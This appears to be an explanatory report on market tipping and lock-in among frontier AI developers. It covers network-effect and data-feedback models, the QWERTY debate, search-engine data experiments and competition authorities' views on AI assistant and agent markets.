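# Market Tipping and Early Warning Signs of Lock-In Among Frontier AI Developers

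## What it means for a market to tip

A market tips when the lead of one firm, or of a very few, begins to sustain itself, so that rivals can no longer catch up by offering something better or cheaper. Customers then pick the leader largely because other customers, or the suppliers who serve them, have already picked it. Economists and competition authorities developed the idea by studying search engines, operating systems, social networks and online marketplaces. They now ask whether it also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

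When a market tips, the losing product can lose nearly all its value even though the product itself hasn't changed. This happened to players for HD-DVD, a format for high-definition film discs. As Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* recounts, one film studio after another announced that it would stop releasing films in the format, and the players became virtually worthless.

### The vocabulary

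The players lost their value through a network effect. In a network effect, a product becomes worth more to each user as more people use it or as more complementary products appear for it, and worth less as those users or complementary products disappear. The effect is direct when people value a product for its other users, as when they join a messaging app because their friends are on it. It is indirect when they value what others make for the product. For example, studios write games for a console that has many owners, and those games attract more owners.

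The strength of such effects depends on whether customers use one supplier or several. A traveller who compares three hotel-booking sites before paying is multi-homing. Someone who uses the same search engine for every search is single-homing, often out of habit. *Market tipping* (2025), by the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, points out that most people use only one search engine even though others are free and a click away. Single-homing alone does not tip a market. Most newspaper subscribers take a single morning paper, but many papers survive because readers want different things.

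Customers can also face switching costs, which are the money, time, data or skill they sacrifice by changing supplier. A listener who gives up a music-streaming service, for example, loses playlists and recommendations built up over years. Lock-in occurs when these costs exceed the benefit of moving to a better rival. A small company may keep an accounting program that its staff dislike because moving ten years of records would cost more than a better program would save.

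Contestability is the degree to which a rival with a better or cheaper product could realistically take the leader's customers. A large market share does not prove that a market has tipped, because the leader's position may still be contestable. For example, the only bakery in a village has the whole market, but its position is contestable if another baker could rent the shop across the road and win over half the village in a month.

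Dominance is a legal term for market power strong enough that a firm can act largely independently of rivals and customers. For example, the European Commission found that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had "at first sight" held a dominant position in consumer messaging across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). European law allows a firm to hold a dominant position but prohibits it from abusing that position.

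### Definitions that disagree

In May 2025, the Danish authority published guidance on how it would judge whether a market has tipped or soon will. The guidance defines tipping as a change from competition among many firms to a "winner-takes-all" scenario, in which one or a few firms dominate and face very little competitive pressure. Strong network effects are essential in this account but do not seem to be enough without another condition, such as economies of scale, a data advantage or users who want much the same thing. The authority concedes of tipping that "there is no general consensus about how it should be defined", nor about how to assess it in an actual case.

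Even the guidance is inconsistent about how many winners a tipped market can have. Its introduction describes a single "market winner", while the formal definition a few pages later allows for several. The difference hardly matters for internet search, but it matters a good deal for frontier AI, where a handful of firms lead. Under the narrower wording, a market with three stable leaders would not count as tipped, even if other firms posed little threat to them.

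Economists who build models instead treat tipping as a quantity. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* defines it as the increase in a firm's market share dominance that indirect network effects cause. Measuring it requires a model that predicts how concentrated the market would be without those effects. If the model gives the leader 50 percent of sales without them and 80 percent with them, the effects account for 30 percentage points of its share. A market where one firm held 90 percent only because it had a better factory would not have tipped by this measure. The approach isolates the contribution of network effects, but it offers no threshold for an authority that must decide whether a market has tipped.

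Lawyers tend to want a threshold for tipping, but they put it in different places. *Tipping in digital platform markets* (2020) reports the positions of speakers on a panel that Concurrences, a competition-law publisher, held with Facebook among its partners. James Tierney, of the law firm Orrick, described tipping as customers disproportionately choosing one firm's product until it becomes the de facto standard. Nicolas Petit, a professor of competition law at the European University Institute, set a stricter test, under which a market has tipped only once it has certainly reached a stable equilibrium and rivals' price cuts and innovations are no longer enough to upset it. He noted that the European Commission had equated tipping with the complete elimination of competition. Read literally, the Commission's standard might exclude even internet search, where small rivals survive.

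Whether a market counts as tipped can therefore depend on the definition. If three firms hold most of the sales, keep overtaking one another and face no threat from outsiders, the market has arguably tipped under the broader wording of the Danish definition, but not under Petit's.

### If a tipped market reopens

A market can tip and later reopen, even if tipping is defined as a lead that sustains itself. The Danish authority rejects the argument that if rivals eventually overcome the leader, the market had never tipped, because this assumes that market conditions are fixed and that firms' own behaviour cannot change them. A winner may grow complacent and let its product fall behind, as Microsoft did with its web browser. The leader may handle a new technology badly, as the leading maker of film cameras did when photography went digital. Users' tastes may also shift, or a regulator may step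 in.

The authority also considered requiring a lead to last a minimum number of years before it counts, but decided against it. Nobody can say how many years would be right, and an authority that had to wait that long could never prevent a market from tipping.

This is a sensible answer for an enforcer, but it makes "tipped" a claim about what would happen if conditions stayed roughly as they are, and in AI they rarely do for long. Someone who wrongly calls a market tipped can always say afterwards that a shock untipped it. The claim can be tested only if the person making it says beforehand which events would count as shocks and which, such as a rival's better model, should make no difference. Search may become a test case. The Danish authority considers search to have tipped to Google and thinks generative AI may disrupt it, but says it is too early to tell.

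### Demand and cost

A tipped market can look like a natural monopoly because one firm may end up serving everybody in either case, but the causes differ. A natural monopoly arises from costs. Two water companies in the same town would each have to lay their own pipes, so one company can always supply the town more cheaply than two. In a tipped market, the cause is demand, as users stay because other users stay. The Danish authority takes the distinction from a 2019 report for the European Commission by Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer, which attributes returns to scale to technology and the incumbent's network advantage to the difficulty users have in coordinating a move.

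The two differ in what would happen if all the customers could agree to leave for a better rival. A social network would lose its users overnight, but a town would still need a second set of pipes before its residents could switch. The remedies differ for the same reason. Letting the users of one messaging app write to the users of another weakens a network effect, but no such rule makes pipes cheaper.

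Frontier AI fits neither picture well. Training a leading model requires very large spending before the first sale, which fits the cost explanation. But the cost of inference, meaning running the trained model to answer requests, keeps growing with use, and the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, from the French competition authority, puts it well above the cost of training. A water company has no comparable cost once its pipes are in the ground. On the demand side, the Danish authority saw no strong sign that one person's use of a chatbot makes it directly more valuable to the next person, although usage may yield data that improve it. It concluded that weak network effects might keep the market for AI models from tipping in the strict sense but still leave it highly concentrated and hard to contest. Customers with no alternative would not notice the difference, but it matters to an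 authority choosing a remedy.

### When tipping helps users

Tipping can leave users better off. When everyone uses the same messaging network, for example, people don't need five incompatible apps to reach each other. The Danish authority accepts that a single provider may deliver more value than many small ones where network effects and economies of scale are strong. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* likewise says that tipping may be beneficial if one platform's efficiencies are large enough.

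Petit argues that tipping is an efficient process because firms compete fiercely before the market tips, and the outcome eliminates fragmentation and duplication. He would therefore have antitrust authorities leave tipping markets alone and spend their resources on markets that have already tipped. In his view, anyone who objects to tipping itself must first show that markets regularly tip to inefficient products and that restoring competition afterwards is excessively costly.

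The problem with this argument is that users get low prices while firms compete for the lead, and any harm comes later. The Danish authority warns that firms in a market with tipping characteristics may be tempted to price below cost and recover the losses from monopoly profits once they have won. Cheap and fast-improving products are weak evidence of lasting competition, because a market that is tipping can have them too.

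### The markets in which frontier developers compete

Frontier developers sell several products to different customers. The best known are consumer assistants, the chatbots people use through an app or website. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. China's DeepSeek is another. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) lists it as one of three assistants that together accounted for nearly all the time people spent in such apps. Developers usually offer a free basic version and paid tiers.

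Software makers buy access to the model itself through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. They can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This market has many sellers. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, though only eight of the 47 offered the best performance available at some price.

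Agents carry out multi-step tasks. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, changes it, runs the tests and corrects its mistakes. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the main operators, with more than 84 percent of the world market between them. It places Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also operate in other layers of the industry, behind them, along with the younger firms Mistral AI, Perplexity AI and xAI. Entering this business is easier than training a model, because a company can build an agent on someone else's model. The Autorité found that growing in it is harder, because the large technology companies can put their own agents into operating systems, browsers and office software that people already use. A company that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic also depends on a supplier that sells agents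 itself.

These markets can have different leaders. ChatGPT had more than four fifths of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Among American businesses, however, Anthropic had narrowly overtaken OpenAI by May, according to the newsletter airepo's *Apple App Store agents* (2026). The risks also differ. For models, the OECD warns of oligopoly, in which a few firms hold durable leads. It lists tipping as a risk for consumer and business applications, which are subject to network effects, default placement and lock-in. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority thinks one provider is unlikely to dominate text, images, video, sound and code at once. It finds it easier to imagine a single segment tipping, with one firm becoming "the" language model as Google became "the" search engine.

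An authority that treats all AI products as one market may therefore overlook a segment that has already tipped, because the broader market still has dozens of competitors. If it defines the market too narrowly, it may warn of tipping when a firm still faces plenty of competition from products just outside that market.

A firm can also use its power in one market to gain power in another. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while the Commission was still investigating. Its preliminary view was that Meta already dominated messaging, but that smaller companies and newcomers could still challenge the large ones in AI assistants. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said the order was urgent because in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

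Whether she is right about frontier AI depends on three questions that economists and authorities still dispute. The first is which of the feedback loops that tipped earlier markets operate among these companies. The second is whether an observer of those earlier markets could have recognised what was coming before one firm became dominant. The third is whether a competition authority can lawfully and sensibly act before the market tips, if the signs appear in time.

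## How network effects tip a market

A market tips only when each purchase makes a product more attractive to the next buyer, which economists call increasing returns. In most markets, growth eventually makes a product less competitive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once builders have used up the best dam sites, which leaves room for other power stations. Network effects are one source of increasing returns. Learning is another, since engineers improve a machine as they watch people use it.

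### Chance and early leads

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models competition between two such technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between them. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every purchase raises the chosen technology's payoff for all later buyers.

Suppose each purchase adds one point to that payoff. A's fans value A 20 points above B, while B's fans value B only 10 points above A. At first all of them buy their favourite, and the lead changes at random, like a gambler's winnings in a coin-tossing game. If A gets ten buyers ahead, its larger following cancels out the preference of B's fans, and every newcomer from then on picks A. The same thing happens in B's favour if B gets 20 ahead. With enough buyers, one or the other is bound to happen. A reaches its required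 lead first about two times in three, so B still takes the market one time in three, although A's fans have a preference twice as strong.

Under diminishing returns, the same random arrivals average out and the market ends up evenly split, but under increasing returns even an observer who knew every cost and taste could not predict the winner. Arthur also argued that once the market has locked in, a small subsidy to the loser has no effect, while a large one may drive out the winner instead. A government that wants to keep both road and rail freight healthy therefore has a very narrow range of subsidies that would work.

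Arthur's model assumes that buyers don't look ahead and that nobody sets prices. Arthur found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that rational expectations about what later buyers will do can make lock-in worse.

### Expectations and compatibility

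Expectations are central to the other founding model, from Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). A buyer is willing to pay r + v(y), where r is the value of the product itself and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network with y expected users. Buyers first guess how large each network will be, and firms then decide how much to sell. Katz and Shapiro consider only outcomes in which the guesses prove right.

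Several outcomes can pass that test even when costs and tastes are the same. In some, one firm sells everything, and in others several firms share the market. If buyers expect a seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. When two incompatible products both sell, their prices differ by exactly what buyers think the difference in network size is worth. If belonging to the larger network is worth $5 more to each buyer, the leader can charge $5 more for an otherwise identical product.

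When all the products work together, their users form a single network, and the model has only one outcome, in which the firms have equal shares. This explains why, as Katz and Shapiro found, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while small firms tend to want it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

Katz and Shapiro (1994) described firms with incompatible products that sell below cost early on as "bidding for future monopoly profits", according to *Network Externalities* (Page and Lopatka, 1997). Some of what later looks like monopoly profit therefore makes up for those early losses.

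How well buyers do in this contest depends on how well they coordinate. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, a short survey based on joint work with Joseph Farrell, argues that if buyers move smoothly to the best deal, firms face unusually strong pressure to offer it. Usually buyers can't coordinate this well, and they may scatter across several networks or all choose a poor product because its maker succeeded in the past. Early buyers also influence which product everyone ends up with more than later buyers do, which Klemperer calls "excess early power". Contracts could in theory solve the problem, such as by promising a refund if the network stays small, but he finds them uncommon in practice.

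A firm that controls customers' expectations may not have to offer the best product. In Klemperer's example, if everyone believes that Microsoft could produce the best software whenever it needed to win customers back, everyone rationally chooses Microsoft, and it may never produce that software.

### A worked example

A small model shows how these forces produce a tipping point. Two products compete, and buyers choose afresh every month. Let x be the leader's market share minus the rival's, so that x is 0 when the market is evenly split and 0.86 when the split is 93 to 7. Let d be the leader's quality advantage and b the strength of the network effect. The yardstick for both is the spread of tastes, meaning how widely buyers would disagree about the two products if they ignored each other's choices. Then:

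next month's x = tanh((d + b·x) / 2)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. The formula follows from a common assumption about how tastes vary, which makes the leader's share next month 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b·x)). The numbers below illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any actual market.

Suppose quality is equal (d = 0) and the market starts with a 51 to 49 split. Near an even split, next month's lead is roughly b/2 times this month's. If b = 1, the lead halves every month and soon disappears. If b = 3, it grows by half each month at first. The split reaches about 57 to 43 after five months and 85 to 15 after ten, then settles near 93 to 7. The remaining 7 percent like the rival enough to give up the larger network. An even split is stable when b is below 2, but when b is above 2, even the slightest lead grows.

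If the trailing firm improves its product enough to gain an advantage of 0.3, its share at b = 3 rises only from 7 percent to about 12 percent. Without the network effect, the same advantage would win it 57 percent of buyers. With an advantage of more than about 0.42, the firm takes nearly all of the market. Before the market tipped, any advantage would have been enough to do this.

| Network effect (b) | Split at equal quality | Advantage the trailing firm needs to recover | Share that advantage would win without network effects |
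|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 to 50 | none | – |
| 3 | 93 to 7 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 4 | 98 to 2 | 1.07 | 74% |
| 5 | 99 to 1 | 1.81 | 86% |

The advantage also has to last. At b = 3, a trailing firm with an advantage of 0.45 needs about 27 months to overtake. If the leader matches the better product in month 20, the market returns to a 93 to 7 split. An incumbent can therefore be late with every improvement and still keep its customers, as long as it catches up before its rival overtakes it. Once the two products are equally good, which firm is ahead depends on the market's history and can't be determined from quality alone.

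### What weakens the effect

A market that would otherwise tip can stay open if b falls below 2, for example because the products are made more compatible. If users of one product get a fraction c of the benefit of the other product's network, the effective strength of the network effect falls to b × (1 − c). At b = 3, an even split becomes stable once the products are more than one-third compatible, so an authority may not have to require full compatibility.

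Differentiation works against tipping when buyers' tastes vary, because buyers with strong preferences are less influenced by what others choose. Tanjim Hossain, Dylan Minor and John Morgan tested this in laboratory markets, described by Kellogg Insight, where four or eight players, split into two types, chose between two platforms over 15 rounds. They designed half the markets to tip and half to support both platforms, but nearly all tipped, even when the platforms were identical. Giving each type a platform that suited it better did not guarantee coexistence either. Tipping subsided only when the benefit of a suitable platform substantially outweighed the benefit of the higher-quality one. Mild differentiation may therefore not be enough to prevent tipping, which is consistent with the idea of a threshold.

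Multi-homing weakens the effect because a customer who uses both products doesn't have to choose between them. Households that kept their video recorder could buy a DVD player without giving up their tapes. ESMT Berlin's *How do we stop digital market monopolies?*, which summarises research by Özlem Bedre-Defolie and Rainer Nitsche, adds that crowding and distance also weaken the effect. Sellers on a shopping site would rather have fewer competitors there, and a diner gains nothing from a delivery app's restaurants in another city. Distance may only change the scale of tipping, though, since each city's market could still tip separately.

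Real markets often stay divided. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) cites many prominent cases of persistent incompatibility, and its examples include railway gauges, modems and instant messaging. Sometimes a market stays divided because users fail to agree on one standard, even though they would all be better off with it.

### How a better entrant gets through

The formula contains no prices, which can strengthen or weaken a leader's position. A leader may cut prices to protect its position, or raise them to profit from customers who are unlikely to leave. Klemperer calls the second case the "fat-cat" effect. It arises when customers face switching costs and a firm must charge old and new customers the same price. Large shares then tend to shrink, because an entrant can undercut the leader among new buyers. A fast-growing market helps the entrant, since new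 buyers soon outnumber the leader's existing users.

Buyers in the formula also look only at last month's shares. Real buyers try to guess who will win, which can help an entrant with a strong reputation. The IBM PC displaced an established system called CP/M. According to the website Living Economics in its summary of Katz and Shapiro's 1994 article, one reason was that buyers expected anything with IBM's reputation behind it to succeed. In terms of the model, buyers acted as though IBM already had a large share.

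Ownership also affects whether a new technology displaces an old one. A single owner of a new technology can afford to sell below cost, but the many firms that supply the old one under a shared standard cannot, because none of them can count on recovering the loss later. Page and Lopatka describe how a market may then abandon the old standard too readily and strand its remaining users, a problem that Katz and Shapiro call "insufficient friction". Tipping theory therefore does not predict that incumbents always win.

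The theory of network effects predicts that incumbents win more often than the quality of their products justifies. Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, had a rule of thumb that an incompatible newcomer must be ten times better. Klemperer judges that entry against a firm with its own closed network is often nearly impossible, and frequently harder than is good for society. He recommends that policymakers cautiously favour compatibility and scrutinise most closely the markets where a firm chose incompatibility for strategic reasons.

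### The dispute over QWERTY

The typewriter keyboard has long been a main piece of evidence for lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged its letters in the 1870s so that the typing bars would jam less often, and the layout remained after jamming was no longer a problem. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made this the standard example of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of past events. According to AcaWiki's *Clio and the economics of QWERTY*, he attributed the lock-in to technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility. In other words, keyboards had to match typists' skills, each additional QWERTY typist made the layout cheaper for employers to use, and nobody wanted to pay for retraining.

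Arthur had repeated a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, was 35 percent faster than QWERTY. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990, arguing that QWERTY is not demonstrably worse than its main alternative. They later found that the Beta videotape format was no better than VHS, which beat it. Page and Lopatka also report the more general objection that the benefits of a larger network often run out at a size that is small relative to the whole market, in which case several networks can survive.

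This objection applies to the worked example, where b stays the same however large the networks grow. If users care only that a network has at least 10 million members, and two rivals each have 50 million, neither has an advantage. Anyone who claims a market will tip should therefore show that size still matters at the sizes the firms have already reached.

Other research also supports the critics on the facts. Kay (2013) found in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. In a 2009 experiment, Hossain and Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). They concluded that this kind of lock-in is mostly a theoretical concern and seldom a problem in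 actual markets. But laboratory markets are poor evidence for so broad a conclusion, because a few players in a room can switch together far more easily than millions of typists can.

Klemperer thinks the argument about typing speed overlooks how hard it would have been to get typists to wait for a better keyboard. Whether or not Dvorak is better, there was a clear chance in the 1800s that somebody would later design a superior keyboard, and it is hard to see what could have persuaded typists to wait for it. The market therefore never really tested whether waiting was worthwhile. He adds that the critics' wider doubt about the importance of network effects is probably a minority view. In a later reply to his critics, David separated the question of whether history affects an outcome from the question of how much harm it does. The second is much harder to answer because it requires comparing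 what happened with what would have happened under a different history.

The evidence favors the critics in the argument about keyboards. But a market can lock in to a product that was just as good as its rival, as in the worked example whenever d = 0. Users lose little at first. The harm comes later, if the leader raises prices or stops improving its product and users still don't leave. A competition authority therefore needs to know how much better a rival would now have to be for users to switch, and it can do this without proving that the wrong product won.

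### Which network effects AI models have

Direct network effects look weak for AI assistants, as the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority noted. Colleagues who share projects in one assistant benefit from each other's use, but mostly only within their company. The authority still saw clear potential risks of tipping among foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such assistants, but found it unclear how large those risks are.

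An indirect network effect could arise if programmers wrote their tools mainly for the most widely used model. Its strength depends on whether different firms' products work together, which is Katz and Shapiro's test. If a tool built for Claude also runs on Gemini with few changes, the relevant network is the whole industry, and one AI developer's share of it gives little advantage. Shared technical standards would keep b low even if these tools mattered a great deal to users.

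Data could have a similar effect even if users don't care what others choose. Suppose a larger share brings a developer more usage data, and the data improve its model. The quality advantage d then rises with x. If it rises by k for each unit of x, the formula behaves exactly as if the network effect were b + k. A market with no network effect would therefore tip once k passed 2.

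## Whether usage data lets a leader pull away

In a data feedback loop, a firm uses data from people using its product to improve the product, which then attracts more people. For example, Google Maps uses data from drivers' phones on how fast traffic is moving to predict delays, and better predictions attract more drivers.

The loop can break at any step. A firm may have no right to keep the record, or may find nothing new in it. Users may not notice its improvements, and those who do notice a better product elsewhere may still not switch. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) contrasts the loop with ordinary network effects, which don't depend on the firm learning anything. How much a firm learns from new data depends partly on how much it already knows.

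### When data make innovation cheaper

The bleakest prediction for rivals comes from Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*. In their model, two firms compete by improving quality, and the data that customers leave behind make a firm's next improvement cheaper. Raising quality by x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate at all, and α measures how much data matter. The second term is the penalty for lacking data. If α is 0.6, a firm with 80 percent of the market pays a penalty of 0.12 on each unit of improvement, and its rival with 20 percent pays 0.48.

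The firms take turns investing. Customers follow quality, and revenue is proportional to market share, as with a free service that sells advertising. If the smaller firm improves its product, the larger one can match the improvement for less money and restore its lead. The smaller firm foresees this and invests less, so it loses customers and collects less data, which makes its next improvement cost more.

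Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that if the contest goes on long enough, one firm ends up with the whole market from almost any starting point. With α at 0.6 and γ at 1, their formula implies that, of the starting positions in which both firms have customers, fewer than 8 percent allow both to keep some throughout 20 rounds, and fewer than 1 percent throughout 40.

After the market has tipped, neither firm has much reason to innovate. The loser knows that the winner could match any improvement at lower cost, and the winner knows this. The winner may therefore stop improving its product and leave its data unused, because being able to use the data is enough to keep the rival out. Prüfer and Schottmüller add that data from one market can help a firm enter another, so a dominant firm may tip several connected markets in turn. If so, Google's search data might give it an advantage in AI assistants.

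The proof depends on quality having no upper limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a ceiling, the leader would run out of improvements and a rival that kept some customers could catch up. The result also holds when α is tiny, though tipping could then take very many rounds. A round has no fixed length in months or years, so an authority can't use the theorem to work out how long it has before the market tips.

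### When the firm with less data wins

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (working paper 2020, final version 2023), Hagiu and Wright reach a less pessimistic conclusion for newcomers. In their model, two firms compete on price, and customers value each product for what it offers on its own plus what the firm has learned from past use. Each firm has its own learning curve, which may level off. Customers all have the same tastes, so one firm serves everybody in each period. The model can therefore show which firm would win, but not whether a market would stay divided.

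An entrant can still overtake a leader that has a head start in data. Suppose two products are equal except for what they have learned from usage. The incumbent's learning is worth $10 a period to each customer and can't improve further. The entrant's is worth only $4 today, but it would rise by $2 with every period of use until it reached $12. To win customers, the entrant must charge $6 less than the incumbent in the first period, $4 less in the second and $2 less in the third. It can match the incumbent's price in the fourth period and charge $2 more in every period after that.

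If the incumbent would never recover the money it lost by pricing below cost, the entrant loses money on its discounts and profits from the premium it charges later. An entrant that values next period's dollar at 90 cents today expects losses worth $11.22 today and profits worth $13.12, so it enters and wins. At 80 cents, the losses are worth $10.48 and the profits $4.10, so it stays out. To win, the entrant needs a better learning curve and either the patience or the investors to wait for the profits.

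The entrant also needs room to cut its price. Hagiu and Wright point out that if every price were fixed at zero, customers would compare the products as they are today. The entrant in the example would then lose by $10 to $4, even though it would have become the better choice. Free chatbots come close to this case. A newcomer can offer more generous free use, but it can't easily pay people to use its product. Software makers who pay for a model by the token are easier to win with a discount.

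The model distinguishes learning across users from learning within a user. Google Maps learns across users, because data on one driver's delay improves the next driver's route. A smart thermostat learns within a user when it learns a family's bedtime, which doesn't help the neighbours. Within-user learning makes customers reluctant to leave, as an assistant's memory of past conversations might, but it creates no network effect. The conditions for winning are the same for both kinds of learning, but the winner earns more when it learns across users.

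A true network effect appears when a product learns both from each customer's own use and from everyone else's. Customers expect to become attached to the product they choose, so they want the one that will improve fastest, which is the one everyone else picks. Expectations can then decide the outcome, as they do in Katz and Shapiro's model. Hagiu and Wright think this probably happens in search, even though switching to Bing is free. Still, in *Data-enabled learning*, a 2021 policy article, they judged network effects from data to be usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to cause lock-in.

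The two models also give different results for forcing a leader to share its data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the cause of tipping, because both firms then face the same cost of innovation. Hagiu and Wright find that forced sharing can hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data soon has less reason to offer deep discounts now, and the leader can charge more in the meantime.

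### What four times the data is worth

Much of the disagreement is about the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a product's error rate is proportional to n^−a, where n is the amount of usage data and a measures how fast the firm learns. If a is 0.1, a leader with four times its rival's data makes about 13 percent fewer errors, because 4^−0.1 is about 0.87. If a is 0.5, the leader makes half as many errors as its rival.

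The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two such firms as both gather more data. The rival starts with an error rate of 20 percent, and the leader always has four times as much data as the rival.

| Data of rival and leader (million sessions) | Error rates if a = 0.1 | Gap (points) | Error rates if a = 0.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 20.0% and 17.4% | 2.6 | 20.0% and 10.0% | 10.0 |
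| 100 and 400 | 12.6% and 11.0% | 1.6 | 2.0% and 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 and 4,000 | 10.0% and 8.7% | 1.3 | 0.6% and 0.3% | 0.3 |

The leader's error rate is lower by the same percentage in every row, but the gap in percentage points shrinks. When firms learn quickly from data, the leader's advantage starts large but soon becomes hardly noticeable. When they learn slowly, it starts small but lasts much longer, because data must grow a thousandfold before the gap halves.

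However, users may notice whole tasks rather than single steps, which can delay the shrinking. Suppose an agent must get 50 steps right in a row, and one mistake ruins the job. If the rival errs on 10 percent of steps and the leader on 5 percent, they finish about 1 percent and 8 percent of jobs, so both are nearly useless. With error rates of 2 percent and 1 percent, they finish 36 percent and 61 percent. At 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, both finish at least 95 percent. The gap per step shrinks throughout, but the gap per job grows from 7 points to 24 before falling to about 2. A leader in agents could therefore seem to be pulling away while its lead in accuracy per step is already narrowing.

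On a logarithmic learning curve, by contrast, each doubling of the data adds the same amount of quality. The quality gap between two firms therefore depends only on the ratio of their data, and it doesn't shrink as both datasets grow in proportion. If the measure of quality has a maximum, as a success rate does, no firm can follow such a curve forever, but it may do so for a long time.

With a logarithmic curve and the market-share formula used earlier, a market with two otherwise equal products tips if a firm with twice its rival's data wins more than twice as many customers. Those customers then generate new data at more than twice the rival's rate, so the lead grows. If the firm wins only one and a half times as many customers, its lead shrinks.

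### The evidence from search engines

Search is the best place to look for the loop, because every click shows which result a user wanted. But a simple comparison of engines can't isolate the effect of data. Google may give better results because it has more clicks to learn from or because it has better engineers.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided this problem with the help of Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz sorted a week of German queries into five groups by popularity, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each. Cliqz then produced results for all 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from all of its data down to a thousandth, without changing its algorithm. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point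 scale, without knowing which engine had produced them.

For popular queries, Cliqz needed only about a fifth of its data to reach its best quality, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

Rare queries matter because there are so many of them. The least popular three-quarters of distinct queries each came up about once a week, yet together they made up 56 percent of the traffic. Adding the next group up in popularity brought the share to 74 percent. So a newcomer can match the leader on common searches and still disappoint its users on most searches.

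The experiment probably understates the value of data, because Cliqz didn't retrain its algorithm on the smaller amounts. The algorithm could adjust in a Chinese trial that Klein and colleagues describe. When a smaller search engine in that trial lost access to the market leader's search suggestions, clicks on its own fell by 4.6 percent. Neither result shows that a small engine with the leader's data would catch up. Klein and colleagues leave that question open and regard data sharing as necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

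More data on each user may strengthen the loop further. Using Yahoo records, Schäfer and Sapi found in *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (2020) that results for a keyword improve as more people search for it. Their *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023) reported that a search engine learns more efficiently across users when it has more data on each of them. A leader whose users return daily may therefore gain more from each new user than a rival whose users visit monthly, an advantage that studies would miss if they counted only users.

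All of this concerns the step from data to quality. The loop also needs users to respond to quality, and the evidence for that step is much weaker. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied both steps for Google and Bing on desktop computers in the United States.

To test whether more data improves search quality, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. The click-through rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches. They estimate that with Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Their curve fits reasonably well with the Yahoo study, in which they report that going from one search to 5,000 raised the rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. Their own curve implies a rise of about 6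 points over the same range.

To test how quality affects use, they ran a field experiment with 2,354 people who installed a browser extension. They paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and for part of this group the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower among them than among users who saw the normal order. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect or a drop of up to 9 points.

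Allcott and colleagues combined the two steps to simulate what would happen if Google shared its click data with Bing. Google's market share stayed at 88.9 percent. Even if every user were attentive and knew exactly how good both engines were, sharing the data would shift less than half a percentage point of the market. On these estimates, the data feedback loop is far too weak to tip the contest between Google and Bing.

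Unfamiliarity seems to matter much more. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks kept using it once they were free to choose, and most of those said it was better than they had expected. Someone who never tries Bing won't find out that it has improved, so improving it with better data can't win that person over. Google's payments to be the default search engine help keep people from trying Bing.

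Allcott and colleagues call their data-sharing analysis more speculative than the rest of their work. They estimated the learning curve only from new queries, and they didn't model how Google might react. Microsoft also supplied the search logs, though the finding that Bing would gain little from Google's data doesn't favor Microsoft.

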